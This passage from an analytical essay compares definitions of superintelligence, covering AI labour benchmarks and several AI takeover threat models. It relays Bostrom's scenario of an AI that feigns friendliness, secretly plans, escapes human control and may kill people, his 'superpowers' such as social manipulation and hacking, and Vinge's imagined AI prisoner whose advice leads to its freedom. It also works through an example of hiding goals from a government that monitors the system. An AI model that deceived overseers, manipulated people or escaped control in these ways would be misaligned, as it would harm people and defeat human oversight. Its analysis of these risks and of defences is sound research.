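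A system might satisfy either condition without the other. One that outperformed every expert might produce too little because it cost so much that its owner could run it for only an hour a day. A million copies of a mediocre clerk might produce enough but lack the skill. Requiring both conditions excludes these cases, and the word "today's" keeps the output threshold from rising as the economy grows. But "productive activity" could mean revenue, hours of work or value added, which is revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. A supermarket chain's revenue is large mainly because it resells what others have made, so a system could match the chain's value added long before it matched the chain's revenue.

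"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than by comparison with human workers. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many narrow systems could together bring about such a transition even if none were superintelligent, while a superintelligence kept sealed in a laboratory would not. The term is useful for studying the consequences of AI but less useful for classifying a new system, because the effects may take years to appear.

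Profit is a simpler economic measure. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in their agreement as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check a profit figure, but profit depends on competition and pricing as well as ability. A chatbot of modest ability might earn that much if it had a billion paying subscribers, and a system that surpassed every expert would earn nothing if its developer gave it away. In October 2025 the companies announced a revised agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel can consider evidence other than profit, but it still needs a definition of AGI.

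### Why use paid work

The all-areas standard refers to "domains of interest" but does not specify whose interest counts. Payment is evidence that somebody wants the work done. For example, a company that pays an accountant $3,000 to close its books wants that work done and will complain if the books are wrong. Researchers can observe millions of such payments, so they do not have to rely on their own view of which mental abilities are important.

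Wages also provide a common unit for weighing a system's gaps, whereas defenders of "virtually all domains" have to judge how serious each exception is. On the economic standard, writing poor limericks barely counts against a system, because hardly anyone earns a living from them, but being unable to teach or nurse is a serious gap.

Paid work is easier to sample than cognition as a whole. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks in each occupation, and official statistics show what each one pays. A tester can draw tasks from the list and give them to both an AI system and a professional.

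Perhaps most importantly, paid work affects how people live. An accountant has more reason to care whether AI can do accountancy than whether it is better than her at all ten of the faculties that Google DeepMind proposes to test. Her wages pay her rent, taxes on wages provide much of government revenue, and a state can turn economic output into power. Employers also pay for scientific research and programming, so the standard covers much of what people hope for or fear from superintelligence.

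### Superhuman specialists

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two co-authors agree that AI can be enormously useful without being general, but they reject OpenAI's definition. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, starts from the claim that human intelligence is not general either, and that it seems general to people because it covers the things they care about. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with the best computers and is considered good only because other humans are worse.

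Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in another sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his co-authors doubt this. They add that even if it were true, people could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because their time, memory and attention are limited.

They then argue that a goal of AI research must be achievable and consistent, and that there must be a clear way to measure progress towards it. In their view, superiority at every computable task is unachievable, and calling the human range of abilities "general" is inconsistent. They think OpenAI's definition provides no clear way to measure progress, because testers would have to compare the system with humans on an ever-growing set of tasks.

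They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. For example, the system need not know any accountancy today, provided it can learn to do it better than accountants.

The paper predicts that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones because computing power and training are limited. AlphaFold, for example, greatly improved protein structure prediction because its developers designed it for that task. Training one model on many tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but it can harm performance when they compete for the model's capacity. The paper argues that the AI used to fold proteins should not also be used to fold laundry. It also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem,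 which states that no single learning method works best on every possible problem.

The theorem is weaker support than it appears. It covers all possible problems, including those with no usable pattern, whereas human tasks are a small and highly structured subset. A generalist AI might also lose to the best protein-folding program and still be better than every human chemist. That would be a reason to buy the specialized program, but the generalist could still be superintelligent.

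The paper words this proposal in two ways, one closer to the economic standard than the other. The abstract requires a system to learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do", while the formal definition covers any human task. The formal definition is about as broad as Good's, though it applies to what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. For tasks that humans can't do, the paper requires "utility" but doesn't define it, naming economic value and societal agreement as possible tests. Speed of learning is also an incomplete measure, since a system might learn a job in an hour but never do it better than a trainee.

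Companies already use "superintelligence" to describe specialised systems. In June 2025 Microsoft published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which reported that the company's diagnostic system solved 85.5 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A group of 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent, though they had to work without colleagues or textbooks. Such a system is at most a narrow superhuman one, since it cannot draft a contract or design a bridge, and the word "medical" makes that clear as long as people keep it. Even within medicine, the test covered only diagnosis from written cases, not examining a patient or telling a family bad news.

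### Two attempts to measure it

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measure how well AI does paid work on a computer, but their results have been very different.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. They took the occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, provided that digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of the job. The workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and each task's dollar value is the time it takes multiplied by the occupation's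 median hourly wage.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled human and AI work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 per cent of its work rated at least as good as the human's. The grading is somewhat uncertain, because two experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time. Graders could also sometimes guess which model had produced the work, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

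Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used finished jobs in *Remote Labor Index* instead of writing new ones. They bought most of these jobs from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 projects after checking that each included the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200 because a few large projects raised the averages.

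In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people independently judge whether the AI's work on each project satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

The best system passed only 2.5 per cent of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, and a ranking of 10 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 41.3 per cent, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Anthropic had released the model the day before. Claude Opus 5.5 had led an earlier Scale Labs ranking with 21.25 per cent, so one new model almost doubled the record.

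Better models account for only part of the rise in scores from 2025 to 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much stronger set-up for the July tests. Each model could work for up to 24 hours per project, use more than 30 professional applications and have a second AI agent criticise its work before submission. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, compared with at most $30 at launch.

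The gap between top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index was widest in early 2026. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives those scores as 74 per cent and 4 per cent. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing and usually requires Office files, while the Remote Labor Index favours products that an evaluator can inspect by eye or ear, such as animations, music and 3D models. A model that writes a good report may still make errors in design work, such as placing a house's windows differently from one view to the next.

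The freelance projects also take people about four times as long, which Brand and Burnham think contributed to the lower scores. Later evidence makes this less likely, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on its index does not fall as the human working time rises. Current models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The lower scores therefore seem to be due more to the content of the projects than to their length. Software may also have lowered the early scores, since programs such as Photoshop did not run on the desktop system that some of the models had to use.

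Even full marks on both tests would not show that AI could replace whole occupations. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people or require a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out direct contact with clients. Both exclude physical labour. If AI scores highly, Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more of their time delegating to it and checking the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

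A definition of superintelligence also needs to say by how much a system must outperform humans. A perfect score could mean only that the system had matched the professionals every time. The Remote Labor Index has a second measure that can go higher, an Elo rating like those used in chess. It sets the human baseline at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so evaluators would prefer the work of a system rated 1,400 to the human's about 91 per cent of the time. But some work leaves little room for such a lead, because a price quotation with the right products and total cannot be much better than another correct one.

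### Valuable work without a wage

The economic standard misses unpaid work. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper, even if she goes on doing the same work. Similarly, childcare is economically valuable work, at least as wage statistics measure it, only when someone is paid to do it. If two parents paid each other to swap children for the day, a system that is bad at looking after toddlers would score lower, even though the work itself had not changed.

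Economists can account for some unpaid work by valuing care at the wage of a nurse or childminder. Friendship is harder to value this way. People can hire a sympathetic listener for an hour, but most want a friend who is not there for the money, so the listener's fee is a poor estimate of what friendship is worth. A system that surpassed humans in all paid work could therefore still be a poor companion.

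Prices also reflect how much money buyers have. A drug for a disease of rich countries may earn far more than one that would save more lives in poor countries. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to economic definitions of AGI partly because these definitions reduce complicated questions about society and science to economic metrics. They think financial incentives can lead researchers to adopt goals with little scientific or social merit. This objection is stronger against using economic value as a research goal than against using it to describe a system, since one can measure how much paid work AI could take over without thinking that it should do so.

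### When automation changes the weights

Automation tends to lower the price of the work it takes over, so a score based on wages can fall while the system's abilities stay the same. Suppose a small town has only two occupations, bookkeeping and nursing. An AI system outperforms every bookkeeper but cannot nurse. Its score is the share of the town's wage bill that goes to work it does better than people:

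score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the wage bill of occupation i, and sᵢ is 1 if the system outperforms humans at it and 0 if not. At first few people use the system. Then clients begin to switch, the remaining bookkeepers have to cut their rates, and nurses get a small rise.

| | Hours | Hourly wage | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, before | 1,000 | $60 | $60,000 |
| Nursing, before | 1,000 | $40 | $40,000 |
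| Bookkeeping, after | 500 | $30 | $15,000 |
| Nursing, after | 1,000 | $45 | $45,000 |

The score before the switch is 60,000 out of 100,000, or 60 per cent, so the system outperforms humans at most of the town's paid work. Afterwards it is 15,000 out of 60,000, or 25 per cent. If clients pay $5,000 a year for the system and the score counts that spending, it rises only to 20,000 out of 65,000, or about 31 per cent. If every client switched, people would earn nothing from bookkeeping, and the score based on their wages would be zero even though the system had taken over the entire profession.

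Real prices do not always move this way. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared and moved towards cheaper freelancers, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7 per cent of digital freelancers had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply, but 45 per cent had more work than a year earlier and only 15 per cent had less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets. If lower prices attract enough new customers, total spending on a kind of work can rise.

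A tester can avoid the problem by keeping the original prices. On the weights from before the switch, the town's system scores 60 per cent in both years. The Remote Labor Index takes this approach in its "dollars earned" measure, which values each completed project at the price of the original human work, however cheap such work later becomes. Another measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI would reduce the cost of the whole fixed set of projects. Suppose the set contains a $200 logo and an $800 animation, and AI can make an acceptable logo for $20 but fails at the animation. The cost falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18 per cent.

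However, fixed prices become outdated. In a country where most paid work was once farm labour, self-driving tractors and harvesters might outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" by the old weights, but nobody would call them superintelligent. Updating the weights every few years would include new occupations, but would also reintroduce some of the fall in the score. A definition based on economic value therefore needs to specify which year's economy it refers to.

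### Ability and deployment

A definition based on economically valuable work also needs to separate what a system can do from what people use it for. Patwardhan and colleagues test ability directly because adoption lags behind it. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because firms and regulators had to change their procedures first. Economic output would not have shown what those inventions could do when they first appeared.

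Job cuts are no better as a measure of ability. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The count reflects what managers decided and how they explained it. Some may have cut staff because they expected AI to do the work later, and others may have blamed AI rather than admit that sales were falling. Conversely, the law may require a hospital to keep its radiologists even if a machine reads scans better.

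People can also keep a job that a machine does better. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because typing would take up time she could sell to clients. Similarly, the owner of a scarce and expensive system might use it only for drug research and leave the bookkeeping to people.

Superintelligence seems better defined by the work a system is able to do than by the work it actually does. Under the second definition, a law that banned AI from hospitals would make every system count as less intelligent, even though its abilities had not changed. OpenAI's 2023 description is ambiguous on this point, since "carry out as much productive activity" as a large corporation suggests work that the systems actually do. Changing the wording to "could carry out" would include a system that its developer has not yet released. Testers would then have to estimate how much the system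 could produce, which depends on how many copies the developer's computers can run.

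## Superior in the domains that confer power

The strategic standard counts a system as superintelligent if it outdoes humans in domains where success brings control over events, however badly it does elsewhere. Generals, political strategists and computer-security experts work in such domains, but they earn a tiny share of a country's wages. Surpassing all of them would therefore hardly raise a system's score on a measure based on paid work, although its owner might use it to win an election or a war.

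Most writers who single out the abilities that confer power do not define superintelligence by them. Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest, and he uses his list of strategic abilities to explain how a superintelligence could gain power. Others use similar lists to argue that AI can become dangerous before it is superintelligent. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to defining superintelligence by power, with a clause on disempowerment.

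### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book has a chapter on "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists six, with the use that an AI trying to take control of the world might make of each:

- intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation: winning support, steering what people do and escaping human control;
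- hacking: stealing computing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control;
- technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

Strategizing depends on the other abilities more than they depend on it. A system that planned brilliantly but could not earn money, invent technology, persuade people or hack computers would have little means of carrying out its plans. Great wealth, however, could let a system do a lot of damage even if its plans were mediocre.

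Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A program that could outwit any individual security expert would not have the hacking superpower if the world's experts, working together and using their own software, could keep it out. But a system with the hacking superpower need not be good at anything else, so it could fall far short of being better than humans in all areas.

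He also argues that a system with one of these abilities may be able to acquire others. An AI that was excellent at AI research but socially inept could give itself better social skills. A 2020 blog post on chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that a system able to improve its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach". Other superpowers can help less directly, since a system that earns enough money can hire programmers and lobbyists, and one that is persuasive enough may get researchers to improve it.

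Intelligence amplification seems the most useful ability for an AI to start with, because money can buy only what somebody is able to sell. But using one ability to gain others takes time, and other people may block it. Two readers commenting on *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about an AI that was unbeatable at trading shares. One thought that an AI with trillions of dollars would give its masters power in other areas, including the means to develop more general AI. The other replied that people would close the world's stock markets, or require buyers to sign on paper in person, before letting one trader become so dominant.

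Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position an agent needs for a takeover. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". Unlike a superpower, which is an ability, a decisive strategic advantage also depends on what the agent controls and who opposes it.

In his takeover scenario, researchers first build a "seed AI" that helps more and more with improving itself. It then takes over most of that work, which sets off an intelligence explosion. It may also develop any superpowers it still lacks. Next it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps by killing humans at the outset to remove opposition. It needs the ability to improve AI first and can gain the other abilities later.

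The forum entry points out that domination may be harder than destruction, because a ruler may also have to withstand every present and future attack. An AI that wiped out humanity and destroyed itself in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so a definition of superintelligence that required one would exclude some of the systems people have most reason to fear.

### Danger before superintelligence

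A system may not need anything close to Bostrom's superpowers to be dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems with "advanced capabilities", meaning they outperform the best humans at certain kinds of work that, done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. Several smaller systems can meet the condition together if they can automate the tasks almost fully.

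This is a lower bar than Bostrom's, because Carlsmith compares a system with the best humans, while Bostrom compares it with the rest of civilization. A system could be a better military planner than any officer and still lose to a general staff of thousands with good computers. Carlsmith warns that outperforming the best individuals, even by a wide margin, does not imply outperforming the best human organisations with the best technology, which may include AI systems.

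He does not present the condition as a definition of superintelligence, and he thinks a system can meet it without being superintelligent, or even AGI. He deliberately includes weaker systems, some of which might pose little threat even in large numbers, because he has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger.

Besides capability, his argument requires that the system make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that it understand what gaining power over people would allow it to do. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks this understanding because it models only the board.

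Carlsmith admits that "advanced capabilities" is imprecise. For a more precise threshold, he favours the one from the expert surveys, at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is awkward for the strategic standard, because his attempt to make it precise again involves counting nearly every task. However, he thinks the danger could arise before machines reach that threshold.

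In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) claims that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it is "superior to humans in a few strategic domains". He makes this claim in one sentence near the end of a paper on whether human intelligence is general, and he doesn't name the domains or argue for the claim. He equates superintelligence with a machine that can learn anything learnable, so he supports superiority in strategic domains as a test of danger but not as a definition of superintelligence.

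### Superintelligence or savant

A separate word for narrow systems would help distinguish them from superintelligence. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains, and keeps "superintelligence" for systems that meet Bostrom's 2014 definition. Some people call savants "narrow superintelligence", but Sotos objects that this term is wordier and corrupts the accepted meaning of "superintelligence".

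The terms "savant" and "superintelligence" leave a wide gap between them. Sotos illustrates them with an imaginary set of 20 domains, in which the savant surpasses humans in two and the superintelligence in 17. A system that surpassed humans in nine would fit neither term well, even though those nine could include everything on Bostrom's list. "Savant" is also a poor warning, because it covers pocket calculators as well as programs that predict how proteins fold.

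Sotos's larger argument is that the risk from a mind depends on its means of affecting the world. He calls the mind, which has some degree of intelligence, the "central system", and its means, such as weapons, laboratories and words, the "peripheral systems". Even a brilliant mind can't hurt anyone without peripheral systems, but an ordinary one can kill on a huge scale if its peripheral systems are powerful. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and Sotos remarks that it could not have killed a million people in two years if it had been in Switzerland.

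He concludes that the nearest danger is a malicious person using savant software, especially in biotechnology. For any threat from a superintelligence using existing peripheral systems, he sees a corresponding threat from a person and a savant using the same systems. He also expects the savant to come first, because a superintelligence has to excel at everything, including biotechnology. This argument is convincing if AI abilities develop unevenly, but one general system could conceivably become superhuman in many domains at about the same time.

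Sotos supports his conclusion with a calculation. Suppose that N people or machines are able to end civilization, and that each independently has a small probability P of doing so in any given year. The median time that civilization survives is then approximately

ln 2 / (N × P) years.

With 3,000 people and a P of one in a million, the median is 231 years. If a superintelligence with the same P joins them, N becomes 3,001 and the median falls by only 28 days.

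This result assumes that a superintelligence is no more likely to end civilization than one of the 3,000 people. Sotos also considers a far more murderous machine, with a P of 0.05, which counts as much as 50,000 such people. On his formula, adding it to the 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He considers 50,000 people with the ability to end civilization a more probable and more immediate prospect than such a machine. As a rough guide, he counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance, the median would already be 3.8 years, and the machine would shorten it by only about ten months. He calls these estimates speculative, and scientific knowledge alone may not be enough to cause such a disaster.

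The calculation also leaves out any loss of control that does not end civilization. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. People could lose control over their future this way without a laboratory accident or war. Sotos's figures do not show that superintelligence is unimportant, though he may still be right that savants deserve attention sooner. He also shares the strategic standard's main premise, that a system needs only a few abilities to be catastrophic.

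### The case for an earlier alarm

The best argument for the strategic standard is that an all-areas standard could take effect too late. A system might do better research than any laboratory, plan better than any army's staff and persuade better than any political campaign, but still advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. A strict all-areas standard would not count this system as superintelligent, so a law using that standard would not cover it. If the system acquired common sense five years later, the law would begin to apply, but by then the system might have gained so much money and support, and spread to so many computers, that nobody could enforce the law or switch it off.

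The gaps may also last much longer than five years. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* suggests that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. It argues that such errors alone do not show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. If the paper is right, the law in this example might never apply.

Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the abilities that worry them, as Yudkowsky advises and as Carlsmith does with "advanced capabilities". A petition to ban "superintelligence", however, depends on what the word means. With "virtually all" in its definition, the word could still cover a system that makes the car wash mistake, but not one that is also poor at teaching, comforting people and a dozen other things that have little to do with its power.

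A definition that raises the alarm earlier will also raise some false alarms. A ban on every system that outperforms the best engineers would probably cover a lot of harmless design software. Testers also have to check each strategic ability separately. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautions that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it, so a system that is superb at hacking may be hopeless at strategy. Researchers can already measure hacking and persuasion in AI systems, but it is harder to test whether a system could plan and win a long political struggle.

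### Power depends on the opposition

One problem with the strategic standard is that the same ability can bring a lot of power in one situation and very little in another. Carlsmith writes that an AI system's success in seeking power depends on its capability and on the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. A skilled hacker has to get past whatever defences exist at the time. Research may require laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. To run many copies of itself, an AI system needs computers, which people may own and guard. It may also have to compete with other AI systems, some of them working for the defenders.

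Carlsmith cites the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". Roughly, a system has a supercapability if it can do something far better than humans, and a superpower if this also puts it far ahead of its opponents. If two rival countries had equally superhuman hackers, both would have the supercapability but neither would have the superpower.

According to the forum entry on decisive strategic advantage, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The atomic bomb lost much of its strategic value far more quickly. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and people still argue about whether it could have used that lead to dominate the world. Twenty years later, an attack with the same bombs would have invited nuclear retaliation from the Soviet Union.

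Bostrom considers the opposite extreme, in which there are no opponents. He asks what abilities a "wise singleton" would need to take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton is internally coordinated and has no rivals, and a wise one is patient and careful about risks to its existence. He thinks human intelligence would be enough, as would some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas. A definition based on what a system could eventually control, with no mention of opponents, might therefore count ordinary human abilities as superintelligent.

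If superintelligence meant having enough power to prevail, a system could qualify one year and fail to qualify two years later because banks and governments had improved their security, even if its own abilities had not changed. The economic standard has a similar problem when automation lowers wages, and both definitions could address it by naming a reference year. This one would test a system against that year's experts and defences. But its list of domains would still gradually become outdated. For example, persuasive speeches would probably bring less power than they do now if everyone had a reliable AI assistant that checked political claims.

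Another objection is that power is not the same as intelligence. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis answers that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

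There are also many cases of power without intelligence. Sotos notes that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year. Some readers of Bostrom give the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, but Sotos attributes the fall of Aztec civilization to smallpox, and a virus has no intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for switching between different ideas of intelligence, including a quantity on a single scale and skill at prediction and planning. Adding "power" as another meaning of the word would make the confusion worse.

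Supporters of the strategic standard can reply that it concerns consequences and does not claim to explain what intelligence is. A government about to lose control of its country has little reason to care whether philosophers would call the system responsible intelligent. Chalmers leaves consciousness out of his argument for a similar reason. On its own, though, the reply is too broad, because it would also count a simple timer connected to a country's nuclear missiles as a superintelligence.

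Carlsmith's wording avoids that result. It covers only the tasks that confer power, and requires a system to outperform the best humans at them. The timer and smallpox fail because they cannot do research, plan a campaign or persuade anyone. A brilliant AI strategist locked in a laboratory would pass, even though it had no power yet.

### One system, two defenders

Much depends on the opposition. Suppose a system surpasses every human team at research and persuasion but cannot reliably pick up a test tube. Its goal is to gain control of a small country using a technology it has designed but nobody has built. To succeed, it has to raise money, recruit people to build the technology, and keep its purpose secret until they finish.

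The first government the system faces defends itself poorly. Officials let the system talk to anyone, nobody reviews its spending, and suppliers don't ask who is behind an order. If the system has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the four steps, provided the earlier ones have succeeded, its chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Its clumsiness hardly matters, because it can persuade people to do the work.

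The second government requires two officials who never deal with the system to approve its payments. It monitors the system's conversations, uses independent AI systems to check its advice, and makes laboratories verify their customers. If each step now has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. The system's clumsiness is a serious weakness here, because anyone it recruits might report it.

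These probabilities are invented, but they show how moderate improvements at each step can produce a large difference overall. The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If the system could make 100 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 0.8 per cent to about 56 per cent. A strong defender would therefore have to notice the early failures and shut the system down.

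Physical work takes time, which gives the defender a chance to prepare. Sotos describes a "vulnerability window" in which even a superintelligence with an excellent plan has to wait for objects that do not exist yet, and human preparation can still defeat the plan. He recommends limiting what any hostile mind could do with dangerous equipment, through measures such as the safeguards on American nuclear weapons. These measures can also work against human criminals, so a government could justify them without knowing whether a superintelligence will ever exist.

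The system might have a decisive strategic advantage over the first government, at least within that country, but it has none over the second. It meets Carlsmith's condition in both cases because it outperforms the best humans at research and persuasion, whichever government is trying to stop it. Under the all-areas standard, its clumsiness could disqualify it in both cases if controlling a hand counts as a cognitive task.

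Carlsmith's condition seems the more useful basis for a strategic definition, because governments need to know what a system can do before they decide what defences to build. If the second government's precautions meant that the system no longer counted as superintelligent, officials might conclude that they could relax those precautions. The system would then be as dangerous to the second government as it was to the first.

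## Human-level thought made faster or more numerous

The all-areas, economic and strategic standards differ in which domains count, but under all three a system qualifies mainly by doing the work better than people. A system could also outdo people by thinking faster or running in many copies, even if it did no single piece of work better than they can. Such a system would be superintelligent under some definitions but not others.

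### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", according to Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. It can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

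*Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It suggests that the collective form probably serves mostly as a means to the other two, since people work together to finish sooner or to do a better job.

Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. It would see a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. (This is a little generous, because a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.)

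Each form is best suited to different tasks, but Bostrom claims each could in time produce the others. A fast mind could spend what feels like centuries designing a better mind. A large collective could divide the same research among its members, and a mind of higher quality could design faster chips or better ways to organise its copies. The claim assumes the first system is already good enough at such research to make progress. Even if the claim is right, it does not settle how to classify a system today, because a fast human-level mind that could build a better one within ten years has not built it yet.

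### Vinge's dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that running a mind faster would make it a very different kind of mind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind that only thinks fast and "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like, but he illustrates the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently expects that it would not, though he thinks cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result.

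Even weak superhumanity, as Vinge describes it, could be enough for an AI system to escape human control. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each of their days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom.

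The dog example shows that extra time is of little use to a mind that cannot build on its own results. Humans can build on theirs. People a thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, and the centuries since have produced calculus, vaccines and computers. But millions of people contributed to that progress, and new generations replaced those who had run out of ideas. One person's mind running for a thousand years might achieve much less. Vinge expects that a mind of fixed capacity would end up repeating itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would go through 3,000 years of thought in under four months.

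Vinge's two categories do not exactly match Bostrom's forms. He considers copying and merging parts of a mind an essential feature of strong superhumanity, and expects strongly superhuman entities to communicate far faster than speech allows. By his account, a group of human-level minds that exchanged thoughts in this way could therefore be strongly superhuman, even if none of its members was remarkable.

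### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combines ability, speed and number in his definition of "powerful AI", the term he uses because he dislikes "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It can do anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer, and it carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

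The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can take on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular specialities. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, again describes millions of copies running at that speed. Fortune (2026) reports that the essay compares powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and that Amodei thought such systems might appear within one to two years.

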